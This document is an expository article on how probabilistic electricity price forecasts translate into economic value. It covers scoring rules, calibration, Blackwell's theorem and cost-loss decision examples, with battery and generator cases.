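# The value of probabilistic forecasts in stochastic optimisation, and what electricity price forecasting shows about it

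## Forecasts, decisions and the electricity market: the background

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible values of an uncertain quantity. For tomorrow's electricity price at 6 p.m., it might give a 10% chance of a price below 40 euros per megawatt-hour and a 10% chance of one above 120. A point forecast gives a single number, usually the mean or the median. Stochastic optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that uses such probabilities to find the decision with the best average result across the possible outcomes.

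Statisticians can measure quite precisely how well forecasts match what happened, but the people who pay for forecasts mostly care whether a better-scoring forecast also earns them more money. Electricity trading is a good place to study this because the exchanges set new prices every day and traders face much the same decision each morning. Yet Hirsch and Ziel (2026) write in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that even there it "remains unclear" how better statistical scores turn into economic value.

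### Decisions and the value of a forecast

A decision problem has an action *a*, which the user picks now, and an outcome *y*, which nobody knows yet. A profit function π(*a*, *y*) gives what the user earns for each pairing of the two. A user who trusts a forecast *F* picks the action with the highest expected profit under it:

$$a_F = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}\,[\pi(a, Y)]$$

The owner of a single wind turbine might have to choose each morning whether to sell one megawatt for a given hour of the next day in the day-ahead auction or later in the intraday market. The outcome is the pair of prices, and the profit is the price in the chosen market. *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, a review of the field by Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), reports that several studies use this choice as a test. If the day-ahead price turns out to be 60 euros and the intraday price 62, a forecast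 of 61 and 60 misses by one euro and two, and an owner who follows it sells day-ahead for 60. A forecast of 50 and 70 misses by ten and eight, but an owner who follows it sells intraday for 62. One day proves little, but a forecaster's errors can be in the same direction for months.

Forecast value is a difference between two expected profits:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\pi(a_F, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(a_0, Y)]$$

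Here *a*₀ is the action the user would take under a stated baseline. Both expectations are taken over the true distribution of outcomes. Using the forecast's own probabilities instead is an easy mistake, and it can make an overconfident forecast look very profitable.

The measured value of a forecast depends heavily on the baseline. Any valuation compares two situations, which can lie anywhere between no information and perfect information, as a chapter on weather information published by Tudor Rose points out. In the wind-turbine studies, the baseline is an owner who always sells day-ahead. Weather forecasters often choose a user who knows only the climate, meaning the long-run frequencies. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), measures the user's savings against that baseline and scales them so that 0 means no better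 than knowing the climate and 1 means perfect knowledge of the weather. The trading equivalent of perfect knowledge is the perfect-foresight profit, which a trader would earn by knowing all prices in advance.

Nobody reaches that profit, even with the best possible forecast, because some uncertainty always remains. A fairer measure is regret, the expected profit a user loses by acting on a given forecast instead of the true distribution. Regret is never negative, but forecast value can be if the forecast is poor and the baseline was a sensible habit. Neither quantity includes the cost of producing the forecast. Some writers would subtract it, but Maciejowska and colleagues remark that studies rarely use computing costs to compare methods.

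### Calibration and sharpness

A predictive distribution can be given to its user as a formula, a list of quantiles or a set of scenarios. The price should be at or below its 90% quantile nine times in ten, and 99 such percentiles describe the distribution for one hour fairly well, but they do not show how prices in different hours move together. In Germany, for instance, renewable producers can receive less subsidy when the price is negative for six hours in a row. The 24 separate hourly distributions (marginal forecasts) are not enough to calculate the probability of such a run. That requires a joint forecast, usually a set of simulated price paths, and Maciejowska and colleagues estimate that a good approximation needs thousands or millions of them.

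A forecast is calibrated if outcomes follow the distribution it states, given that the forecaster issued it. In symbols, for every range of values *B*,

$$P(Y \in B \mid F) = F(B)$$

where *F*(*B*) is the probability that the forecast gives to *B*. If a forecaster issues one particular distribution on a hundred different days, the hundred prices should look like random draws from it. This is the strongest form of calibration that refers only to forecasts and outcomes, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call it auto-calibration. It is also very hard to check, except for yes-or-no events. A forecaster of prices seldom issues exactly the same distribution twice, so there is no pile of matching days to examine.

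Analysts fall back on weaker checks. The most common one takes the probability that the forecast gave to prices at or below the one that occurred. Over many days, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds with four forecasters. All four passed the check by eye, including one whose forecasts were all biased, because its biases cancelled out over the rounds.

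Scenario sets have a calibration problem of their own. Suppose a forecaster draws 20 prices at random from the true distribution and presents them as equally likely scenarios. Read literally, the forecast gives zero probability to every price in between. Resin and colleagues give this as an example of a forecast that is right on average over many repetitions but fails auto-calibration. They think its practical relevance "can hardly be overstated", because so many forecasting methods work by sampling.

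Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each round has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the outcome's distribution given μ. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's distributions are sharper, meaning narrower, and change from round to round. A user of the climatological forecast has no reason to change the decision between rounds, so the forecast can be worth no more than a fixed rule based on past frequencies. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

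### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast *F* and an outcome *y* into one number, *S*(*F*, *y*). In the convention used here, lower is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the true distribution is *G* can expect no better score than by reporting *G*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(G, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S(F, Y)] \quad \text{for every } F$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score under that belief. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004), reverse the sign so that scores are rewards.

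Their paper gives an example of how a scoring rule that isn't proper can reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, the forecaster scores higher on average by reporting a flat distribution on a narrow band around zero than by reporting the true distribution, as long as the band extends less than about 0.83 on either side.

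Taking the logarithm of the density repairs it. The log score is

$$S_{\log}(F, y) = -\log f(y)$$

with *f* the forecast density. It is strictly proper, and it punishes without limit a forecaster who gave almost no density to what happened. It also requires a density, which is awkward for electricity. Ziel and Steinert, whose analysis of German bids Maciejowska and colleagues report, found that prices pile up at certain round numbers, where a smooth density does not exist.

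For a yes-or-no event, such as a price below zero, the standard choice is the Brier score. With *p* the forecast probability and *y* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

$$S_{\mathrm{Brier}}(p, y) = (p - y)^2$$

A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The pinball loss scores a forecast *q* of one quantile, at level α:

$$L_\alpha(q, y) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \\ \alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \end{cases}$$

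Suppose the forecast 90% quantile is 100 euros. The penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the price turns out to be 110, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it turns out to be 90. With penalties in that ratio, the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by choosing a level that the price exceeds one time in ten.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution of a single quantity:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx = 2\int_0^1 L_\alpha(q_\alpha, y)\,d\alpha$$

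In the first integral, *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a price at or below *x*, and the indicator is 1 if the actual price was at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The second integral adds up pinball losses over all quantile levels. Maciejowska and colleagues omit the factor 2 when they write that the average pinball loss converges to the CRPS; it converges to half the CRPS. The omission doesn't change any rankings, but anyone comparing figures across papers should check which quantity each paper reports. A point forecast gives the same number for every quantile, so its average pinball loss is half its absolute error. The factor 2 makes its CRPS equal to the absolute error, in euros, which makes the CRPS useful for comparing point forecasts with probabilistic ones.

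The CRPS separates the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, which the check for evenly spread probabilities does not. A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or about 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one.

The energy score extends the CRPS to joint forecasts of many quantities. It is the average distance between the simulated price paths and the path that occurred, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated paths. Without the subtraction, forecasters would score best by making all their paths the same central path.

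Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution scores better in the long run than any other forecast. But real forecasters never have the true distribution, and two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, consider this unavoidable and advise choosing the score to suit the application.

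### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

In an influential 1993 essay, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Quality is the degree to which the forecast "corresponds to what actually happened", in the words of the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research. Value is the benefit to someone who uses the forecast to make a decision.

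Outsiders cannot observe consistency because they cannot see what the forecaster believes. Proper scores address it indirectly, by removing the reason to report anything other than those beliefs. The idea still applies when forecasters rely mostly on a computer model. One of the top teams in the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition widened or narrowed its model's prediction intervals by hand, presumably because its members did not fully believe them.

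Murphy's remark about forecast quality and value matters most for electricity. He wrote that the relationship between them is nonlinear and may not even be monotonic, so a forecast that improves on some measure of quality may lose value. He added that this can happen unless one respects the many-sided nature of quality. Quality includes calibration, sharpness and accuracy in the particular range of prices on which a decision depends, and a single score reduces all of these to one number.

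### The day-ahead auction and what comes after it

Most European wholesale trading for the next day goes through an auction. Until about noon, generators, large consumers and traders submit bids for every delivery period of the following day. Each bid has a quantity and usually a price limit. For each period, the exchange combines the offers to sell into a supply curve and the offers to buy into a demand curve, and the price where the curves cross becomes the single clearing price. Buyers who bid that price or more pay it, and sellers who asked for that price or less receive it, so a generator that offered power at 30 euros gets 90 if the auction clears at 90. In many North American markets, only generators bid, the grid operator predicts demand, and each node of the network often has its own price.

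The auction timetable determines what a forecaster can know. On the morning of the auction, the current day's prices are already public, because the previous day's auction set them. Grid operators' forecasts of demand, wind and solar output are usually available too. At that point, the first delivery period is 12 to 14 hours away and the last is 36 to 38 hours away. Traders bid for all periods at once, so they cannot see the 8 a.m. price before bidding for 9 a.m.

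For years, most of these auctions had hourly delivery periods. The Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC) uses one algorithm to clear the national markets together and allocate capacity on cross-border lines. SDAC (2025) announced that all European bidding zones would have quarter-hourly periods from delivery day 1 October 2025. The SDAC information paper links the change to the EU's aims to integrate renewable energy and harmonise markets. A trader now faces 96 prices a day instead of 24, and backtests on older data mostly use hourly prices.

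After the auction, companies can adjust their positions in the intraday markets, which open that afternoon or evening. Some of these markets hold further auctions, while others match orders continuously until a few minutes before delivery. Most continuous trading happens in the last three or four hours, when wind and solar forecasts are much more accurate.

Some mismatch always remains, and the grid cannot operate safely if it is left uncorrected. The transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage network, corrects it at short notice, for instance by paying a generator a premium to raise output. The operator also settles with every company whose actual production or consumption differs from its trades. A wind farm that sold 10 megawatt-hours and produced 8 has to pay for the missing 2 at the imbalance price. That price can be far above the day-ahead price or below it,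 and nobody knows it when the auction closes.

### How a battery earns money

A battery buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is dear. Some energy disappears along the way. If *r* is the share that comes back out, the profit on each megawatt-hour bought is

$$r \, P_{\text{sell}} - P_{\text{buy}}$$

Maciejowska and colleagues report *r* = 0.8 for one modelled battery. At that value, the selling price must be at least 25% above a positive buying price for the trade to break even. Hirsch and Ziel apply separate losses to charging and discharging, which leads to the same kind of threshold.

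Italian day-ahead prices for 15 August 2026 show how much a battery's efficiency affects its profit. Borsa Italiana's *Borsa elettrica* (2026) lists these prices, which were published at 13:35 the day before. The cheapest hour was the fifteenth, at 58.25 euros per megawatt-hour, and the most expensive was the twenty-second, at 217.47. A lossless battery would have earned 159.22 euros on each megawatt-hour bought, and one with 80% efficiency would have earned 115.72. In the morning, the price rose by more than 35 euros, from 154.42 in the sixth hour to 190.00 in the seventh, but the battery with 80% efficiency would have lost 2.42 euros on each megawatt-hour bought.

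The owner has to choose the hours before the prices are set, so the choice depends on a forecast. A forecast that picked out the best pair of hours that day would have gained 115.72 euros compared with leaving the battery idle. An owner who routinely charges in the fourth hour and discharges in the twentieth would have lost about 22 euros, so the same forecast gains about 138 euros against that baseline. Forecast value is an average over many such days, but it depends on the baseline in the same way. These calculations also assume that the battery is a price taker, too small for its own orders to move the price.

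### Why price forecasters turned to money

Electricity price forecasting began in the early 1990s, when Britain and the Scandinavian countries opened their power sectors to competition. For a long time, researchers judged forecasts almost entirely by average error. Probabilistic forecasts became mainstream only after the 2014 forecasting competition, and in 2022 Maciejowska and colleagues estimated that they still made up no more than 15% of published articles.

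Percentage errors are popular elsewhere but give absurd results when electricity prices come close to zero, as they often do. An average error also doesn't show who bears the cost of a bad forecast. In simulations described in the 2022 review, Delarue and colleagues found that wrong price forecasts could easily cost a gas-fired plant 20% of its best possible profit, while a coal plant rarely lost more than 10%. Companies also wanted to know whether better models were worth their price. One 2015 estimate was that a medium-sized utility would save about 1.5 million dollars a year from a 1% improvement in its day-ahead demand forecasts, and twice that with price forecasts added.

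Batteries became the favourite test case because the logic is simple. Whoever anticipates prices better should buy lower and sell higher. Hirsch and Ziel list fifteen studies that evaluate price forecasts this way, five with point forecasts and ten with probabilistic ones. There is still no standard procedure, and nearly every study uses its own market, trading rule and baseline, so the reported profits are hard to compare.

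## When better information cannot lower expected profit

Backtested profits depend on the market, the trading rule and the baseline, but decision theory gives one guarantee that holds across all of them. A lone decision-maker who always picks the best action under a calibrated forecast earns, on average, at least as much as one who picks the best action knowing only the long-run frequencies.

### The proof

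The owner of a gas-fired plant has to decide today whether to run it for one hour tomorrow. Running earns 30 euros if the price is high and loses 20 if it is low. Staying off earns nothing. If *p* is the probability of a high price, running has an expected profit of 50*p* − 20, so the owner should run whenever *p* is above 40%. The best expected profit is therefore

$$V(p) = \max(0,\; 50p - 20)$$

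Suppose the price is high on half of all days. With no forecast, the owner runs every day and earns an average of 5 euros a day. A calibrated forecaster then gives a 20% probability of a high price on half the days and 80% on the other half. The owner doesn't run on the 20% days, earning nothing, and runs on the 80% days, earning an average of 20 euros. The average over all days is 10 euros, so the forecast is worth 5 euros a day.

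With more actions and more possible outcomes, the best expected profit is

$$V(p) = \max_a \sum_i p_i \, \pi(a, i)$$

where *p* now stands for a whole distribution and *p*ᵢ for the probability of outcome *i*. (This *V*(*p*) is a level of profit, while forecast value is a difference between two profits.) For any single action, the sum is linear in the probabilities. *V* follows whichever of these straight lines is highest, so it can bend upwards but never downwards, as Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, points out. Mathematicians call such a function convex. To see why it must be, mix two distributions *p* and *r* in shares λ and 1 − λ. The best action for the mixture earns a weighted average of its profits under *p* and under *r*, and neither of those can beat the best action for *p* or for *r*:

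$$V(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) r) \le \lambda V(p) + (1-\lambda) V(r)$$

Calibration enters the proof twice. When the forecaster issues *F*, outcomes follow *F*, so the user's chosen action really does earn *V*(*F*) on average. Calibrated forecasts also have to average out to the long-run distribution *p*, just as 20% and 80% averaged out to 50%. Jensen's inequality, which holds for every convex function, then gives

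$$\mathbb{E}[V(F)] \ge V(\mathbb{E}[F]) = V(p)$$

The left side is the expected profit with the forecast and the right side is the best expected profit without it. The user could always ignore the forecast, so they would depart from their usual action only if they expected to gain by it.

This proof requires calibration in the strong sense. A forecaster who passes only the weaker check, that the probabilities are evenly spread, can still lead the user to the wrong action on most days. If the user takes a miscalibrated forecast at face value, there is no guarantee that it won't lower expected profit.

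The proof also compares the forecast only with the best fixed action, not with decisions based on other information the user might already have. A plant owner who uses the wind forecast every morning already has a higher expected profit than *V*(*p*). Replacing the wind forecast with a calibrated price forecast that ignores the wind could lower that profit. The guarantee applies to this owner only if they add the price forecast to the wind forecast and combine the two correctly.

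Decision analysts have long valued information this way. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Raiffa and Schlaifer measured its value in 1961 by the increase in the user's expected utility, and Howard a few years later by the most the user should pay for it. The two measures are equal for a user who cares only about expected profit. In Howard's 1966 example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Suppose the company expects costs of 480 and believes that the lowest rival bid is normally distributed with mean 1,100 and standard deviation 120. Its best bid is about 966, which wins 87% of the time and gives an expected profit of 422. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it and earn 620 on average, so it should pay up to 198 for that information.

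### Blackwell's theorem

Most users already have some forecast and want to know whether another one is better. The answer is the same for everyone when one forecast is a copy of the other with random errors added. Suppose a forecaster gives either a 10% or a 90% chance of a negative price, each on half the days. A newsletter passes the forecasts on, but on one day in eight, at random, it swaps the two. When the newsletter gives a 90% chance, the price is negative 80% of the time (⅞ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.1). If the editor knows this and prints 80% and 20% instead, the newsletter is calibrated, like the original. But nobody should prefer it to the original, because anyone with the original could add the same random errors themselves.

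Statisticians call this kind of added noise garbling. By Blackwell's theorem, forecast A is at least as valuable as forecast B for every user, whatever their actions and profits, if and only if B is a garbling of A. The newsletter argument proves the "if" direction. The converse is more surprising, because it means that if every user does at least as well with A, some random procedure turns A's forecasts into B's, even if the two forecasters work independently and use unrelated methods.

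Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the newsletter direction in general, but the surprising one only where the unknown state has two possible values. He used the share of forecasts at or below each level *x*, written *F*_A(*x*) for forecaster A, and added it up from zero:

$$c_A(y) = \int_0^y F_A(x)\,dx$$

A is at least as informative as B if and only if *c*_A(*y*) is at least *c*_B(*y*) at every *y* between 0 and 1. To find the garbling, the noise that turns A into B, Blackwell worked from B towards A. He took all of B's forecasts between two levels and replaced each with one of the two levels at random, choosing the odds so that the average stayed the same. Each step spreads the forecasts out, and a suitable sequence of steps converges to A's forecasts. Reversing the steps gives the garbling.

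The general case was still open in 1951. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with settling it for experiments with finitely many possible results. He gave a new proof and removed that restriction.

### From experiments to forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied Blackwell's idea about statistical experiments to people who announce the probability of rain every day. They called one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if adding noise to the first one's forecasts could produce the other's. For calibrated forecasters of a yes-or-no event, the comparison depends only on how often each of them announces each probability. The least refined forecaster announces the long-run frequency every day, and the most refined announces only 0 or 1 and is always right. Roughly speaking, calibrated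 forecasters are more refined the closer their forecasts are to 0 or 1.

An uncalibrated forecaster can still be informative. If it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster announces 80%, a user who knows this record can read 80% as 70%. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that such a correction improves the forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. The correction can't add information that the forecasts lacked.

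When neither of two forecasters is more refined than the other, choosing between them at random doesn't help, because the mixture is never more refined than both. Averaging their probabilities can destroy calibration. If one forecaster always announces 0% or 100% and is always right, while the other always announces 50%, their average is 25% whenever the event doesn't happen and 75% whenever it does.

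A less refined forecaster can still be useful alongside a more refined one. Suppose an event happens half the time, one forecaster announces either 90% or 10%, another announces either 80% or 20%, and their errors are independent. The 90/10 forecaster is better for every user who can have only one. But when the 90/10 forecaster announces 90%, the right probability is 97% if the other announces 80%, and only 69% if the other announces 20%. DeGroot and Fienberg gave the condition under which a forecaster can safely be ignored, and checking it requires knowing how the two sets of forecasts vary together.

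In 1988 Ehrendorfer and Murphy applied this to weather services. If B's forecasts are a garbling of A's, then A's are more accurate and more valuable to all users. But greater accuracy usually does not establish that B's forecasts are a garbling of A's. A smaller mean square error establishes this only if A's accuracy exceeds a fairly high threshold.

In most pairs of forecasters, neither passes Blackwell's test against the other, because the test requires one curve to stay at or above the other along its whole length. The curves can cross when one forecaster is very good at spotting safe days and the other is very good at spotting dangerous ones. A forecaster can fail in more ways when there are more than two possible outcomes, as with a price. DeGroot and Fienberg could not find any set of yes-or-no comparisons that would guarantee a ranking over all the outcomes together, though a linear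 program can check whether a suitable garbling exists.

Two sources that cannot be ranked on single readings can sometimes be ranked on repeated independent readings of the same event. Blackwell asked whether two readings from one such source could be better for everyone than two from the other, and Stein found that they could. Tamuz also describes Moscarini and Smith's result that, for a user with finitely many actions, the probability of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with the number of readings, so the source with the faster rate is better once there are enough readings. This is of little use to an electricity trader, because rival forecasts of tomorrow's price often rely on the same weather data and so are far from independent.

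### Two forecasters and two users

The cost-loss model is the simplest decision problem that shows why a ranking fails. A factory buys its power at the market price and will lose *L* if the price spikes tomorrow. It can protect itself by paying *C* today, for example for a contract that caps the price. In *A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2025) recount the best rule, which is to pay whenever the probability of a spike is above *C*/*L*. A factory that knows only the long-run frequency of spikes, *p*, either always protects itself or never does. In the version set out by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, its average expense is the smaller of *C* and *pL*.

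Let the loss be 1 and let spikes happen on half of all days. Forecaster A announces 0 on one day in six and 0.6 on the others. Forecaster B announces 1 on one day in six and 0.4 on the others. Both are calibrated, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.2. The average expenses are:

| Protection cost | No forecast | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
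| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

When protection costs 0.2, a factory should buy it unless a spike is quite unlikely. A's forecast is 0 on one day in six, so a factory that follows A can skip the payment on those days, which lowers its average expense to ⅚ × 0.2. B's forecasts are never below 0.4, so a factory that follows B pays every day, as it would with no forecast.

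At a protection cost of 0.8, the factory should pay for protection only if the probability of a spike is above 0.8. A never forecasts a probability above 0.6, so A's user never protects and loses 0.5 on average. B forecasts a spike with certainty on one day in six. B's user pays 0.8 on those days and accepts an expected loss of 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.467. Every factory with a protection cost below 0.5 prefers A, and every factory with a higher cost prefers B. Some factories would pay for A's forecasts but gain nothing from B's, and the reverse is true for others.

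There is a neat connection with Blackwell's curves. When the loss is 1, a user with protection cost *C* has an average expense of

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(C, q)] = C - c(C)$$

where *q* is the announced probability. The curve *c* is therefore the amount that this user saves compared with protecting every day. At 0.2, A's curve stands at 0.033 and B's at 0. At 0.8, A's stands at 0.300 and B's at 0.333. The curves cross, so neither forecaster is a garbling of the other.

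If one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for cost-loss users at every possible protection cost, it is also at least as good for every other user who faces the same yes-or-no event, however many actions that user has. Blackwell's proof uses the fact that a straight line plus a weighted sum of the savings of cost-loss users can approximate any convex function of one probability to any desired accuracy.

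The savings from a weather forecast depend on the user. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues report an evaluation of ECMWF forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. Compared with knowing only the climate, the probabilistic forecast achieved up to 50% of the saving from a perfect forecast, and it did best for users whose protection cost was a tenth of the loss. A single forecast from the same centre never achieved more than 25% and helped a much narrower range of users.

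### Small improvements that are worth nothing

Jensen's inequality shows that better information cannot lower expected profit, but the gain can be zero. In the cost-loss example, a factory with a protection cost of 0.2 pays for protection whenever the probability is above 20%, so forecasts that move between 40% and 60% never change its decision. With finitely many actions, each action is best over a region of probabilities, and information that only moves the probability within one region has no value, as *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains.

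In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz had reached the broader conclusion that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value even for users who can adjust their actions continuously. Suppose *V* is a smooth curve and a forecast moves the probability up or down by a small step ε. The slope of the curve contributes nothing, because gains on the upward days cancel losses on the downward ones. The gain comes only from the curvature and is proportional to ε², so doubling the step roughly quadruples it. If the information is useful at all, its returns must therefore increase over some range, and a company can sensibly buy either a lot of it or none.

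The assumptions behind Jensen's inequality all hold here, but the extra assumption that *V* has a kink at the starting probability does not. There is such a kink for a factory with a protection cost of exactly 0.5 when spikes happen half the time. Protecting and not protecting are then equally good, so even a tiny change in the probability in either direction is useful, and the factory gains ε/2.

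The result also depends on how the information arrives. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals. Chade and Schlee note in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* that this assumption would exclude most analyses of how much information to buy. De Lara and Gilotte found a condition on the information alone that makes its marginal value zero for every user, which they present in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*. When the condition fails, at least one user gains from the first small amount of information.

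Two equally accurate forecasts can differ in value. Suppose spikes happen half the time and the factory's protection cost is again 0.2. One forecaster announces 40% or 60% every day, equally often. The other announces 50% on 96% of days, a certain spike on 2% and certain safety on 2%. Both improve the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24. The first saves the factory nothing, because both 40% and 60% are high enough to justify protection. The second lets it skip protection on 2% of days, which cuts its bill by 2%. Small improvements are more likely to save money if they are concentrated on a few days when they can change the user's decision.

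### Risk aversion, flexibility and prior uncertainty

Cautious users are not always willing to pay more for a forecast, and forecasts are not always worth more in uncertain markets or to users with more options. Hilton's 1981 paper *The Determinants of Information Value* concluded that the features of the decision setting and the decision-maker do not consistently raise or lower the value of information. Lawrence's *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information* lists risk aversion, initial wealth and the variability of the state among the factors with no general monotonic effect on that value.

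As risk aversion increases, the value of information can rise and then fall. In an example from *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a department can take a safe 1,000 dollars or a gamble that wins 2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses 2,000 with probability 0.1. A risk-neutral manager takes the gamble, which has an expected profit of 1,600. A perfect forecast raises the expected profit to 1,900, so it is worth 300.

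The paper models cautious managers with the exponential utility 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where a smaller risk tolerance ρ means more aversion to risk. At a tolerance of about $1,970, the manager values the gamble and the safe $1,000 equally and would pay about $870 for the forecast. At a tolerance of $100, the manager would pay only about $230. Buying the forecast is itself a small gamble, because the manager loses the fee even if the forecast is bad news.

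Adding options can likewise raise or lower the value of a forecast. A wind-farm owner whose contract requires day-ahead sales has no use for a price forecast when choosing a market, but one who can choose between the day-ahead and intraday markets can profit from it. If a buyer then offers a contract that always pays the higher of the two prices, the forecast becomes worthless again, because signing that contract is best whatever the prices are.

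Greater risk also does not always make information more valuable, a point discussed at least since *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information* (Gould, 1974). Suppose a battery owner can pay 10 euros a day to keep the battery free for the intraday market. Once the intraday price is known, the owner can trade in either direction and earn the gap between it and the day-ahead price. On half the days the gap is zero, and on the rest it is 20 euros, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Keeping the battery free every day earns nothing on average, and a perfect forecast is worth 5 euros a day because the owner can pay only on days with a gap. If the gap is instead 20 euros every day, still in either direction with equal probability, the price is more uncertain, but keeping the battery free always earns 10 euros after the payment. The forecast is then worth nothing because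 it no longer changes the decision.

None of these examples contradicts the results of Jensen and Blackwell, which assume that only the forecast changes while the user's payoffs and the long-run distribution stay fixed. Comparing a cautious user with a bold one changes the payoffs, and comparing a calm market with a volatile one changes the distribution, so the results do not apply to either comparison.

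### When everyone has the forecast

The assumption that there is only one decision-maker matters more. In a simple example, two battery owners, Ada and Ben, can each discharge at 6 p.m. or 7 p.m. Power will be scarce in one of those hours, and each is equally likely. In the scarce hour, a battery earns 100 euros if it discharges alone and 60 if both do. In the other hour, it earns 50 alone and 30 if both discharge. Ada always discharges at 6 and Ben at 7, so each earns 75 euros on average.

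If only Ada gets a perfect forecast of the scarce hour, she earns 100 euros when that hour is 6 p.m. When it is 7, she joins Ben and earns 60 instead of the 50 she would get at 6. Her average rises to 80, as Jensen's inequality requires, but Ben's falls to 55. Ben then has good reason to get the forecast too. Once he does, both discharge in the scarce hour every day and earn 60, and neither can earn more by switching hours. Each gained by getting the forecast, given what the other was doing, but both end up 15 euros worse off than when neither had it. The proof assumed that the profit function stays the same when the forecast arrives, but Ada's profit depends on what Ben does with the forecast. A price taker with a private forecast is much closer to the single decision-maker in the proof.

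Public information can do harm even if nobody can move the price. Hirshleifer's 1971 article on the private and social value of information described how it can destroy the opportunity to insure. Suppose tomorrow's price is equally likely to be high or low. A generator earns 100 if it is high and nothing if it is low, and a retailer earns the reverse. A fixed-price contract would give each company a certain 50. If someone publishes a perfect forecast before they sign, the company that learns it will earn 100 will refuse the contract. Ahead of the forecast, each company's expected profit is still 50, but it faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a certain 50, which makes a risk-averse company worse off. The proof does not cover this case because it also assumed that the forecast does not change which actions are available.

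The harm from better information depends on what people can trade. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) examined markets in which traders can buy and sell for future delivery but cannot insure against every outcome. Better information could make traders better or worse off when they had only futures contracts, but it almost surely helped once they could also trade options.

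## What a forecast score says about profit

Few pairs of forecasts pass Blackwell's test, so most users choose between forecasts by comparing average scores. Any decision problem defines a proper score, and the standard proper scores are averages of losses over many decision problems. A forecast with a better score therefore earns more on average over some population of users, but the user paying for the forecast may face very different decisions from that population.

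### Profit as a score

Take any user with a profit function π, and score each forecast by the profit of the action it recommends, with a minus sign so that lower is better:

$$S_\pi(F, y) = -\pi(a_F, y)$$

If outcomes follow *G*, the action *a*_G has the highest expected profit by definition, so no other forecast can lead the user to a better one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S_\pi(G, Y)] = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[\pi(a_G, Y)] \le -\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[\pi(a_F, Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}[S_\pi(F, Y)]$$

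This is the condition for a proper score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the same short proof for almost any decision problem. The converse follows directly, because a forecaster whose pay depends on a proper score faces a decision problem in which the action is the forecast to report. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) adds that the score built from a decision problem gives every piece of information the same value as the original problem does. When the baseline is another forecast, the value of a forecast is the difference between the two expected scores.

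A score based on profit is rarely strictly proper. The owner of the gas-fired plant in the earlier example runs it whenever the probability of a high price is above 40%. Forecasts of 45% and 95% lead to the same action and the same profit, so a forecaster who believes 95% loses nothing by reporting 45%. The score could be strictly proper only if different forecasts always led to different actions.

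*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) gives a looser condition, that every forecast has a single best action. This is not enough. If a producer pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between its sale and its output, its single best sale is always the mean of the forecast, so any two forecasts with the same mean lead to the same sale and the same profit.

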